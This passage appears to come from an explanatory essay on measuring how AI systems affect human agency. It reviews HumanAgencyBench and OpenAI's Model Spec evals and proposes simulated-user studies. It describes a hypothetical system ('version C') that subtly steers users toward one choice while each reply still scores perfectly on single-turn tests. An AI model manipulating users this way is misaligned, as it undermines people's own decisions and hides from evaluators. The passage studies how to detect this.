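The newest models in *HumanAgencyBench* were GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, and its results don't reliably predict how later models will behave. Twelve of the older models scored under 10% on asking clarifying questions, while the newest scored between 62% and 81%. Anthropic's scores on maintaining social boundaries fell from around 90% for the Claude 3.5 models to 12.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.

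OpenAI has tested some later models against its own rules, the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that GPT-5.3 Instant complied in 84% of tests and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%, compared with 72% for the older GPT-4o. These figures combine everything from following formatting instructions to handling dangerous requests, so they don't show how often a model steered anyone. The 596 tests cover 225 parts of the Model Spec, an average of fewer than three per part. GPT-5 Thinking marked the responses and also got the highest score, 89%, although people checked the marking guides against their own judgments. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

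Neither set of tests covers months of use. *HumanAgencyBench* sends each model one message and marks one reply, while Guo and Wolfe use short conversations and plan to add longer ones. A system that favoured the encouraging wording 60% of the time could get full marks for every answer, because each would be accurate and leave the decision to Ana. Sturgeon and colleagues expect long and repeated conversations to affect people's agency too, and recommend studying these next.

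They also suggest using language models to simulate users in longer conversations. Researchers could simulate Ana, who is thinking of leaving, and her colleague Bea, who wants to stay, and have each ask a system 200 questions. They could then check whether its answers leaned the same way for both, and whether that changed when a simulated user began to react differently. This could reveal a system like version C, but it couldn't show what happens to a real nurse's marriage, so it wouldn't replace a study that followed real users for months.
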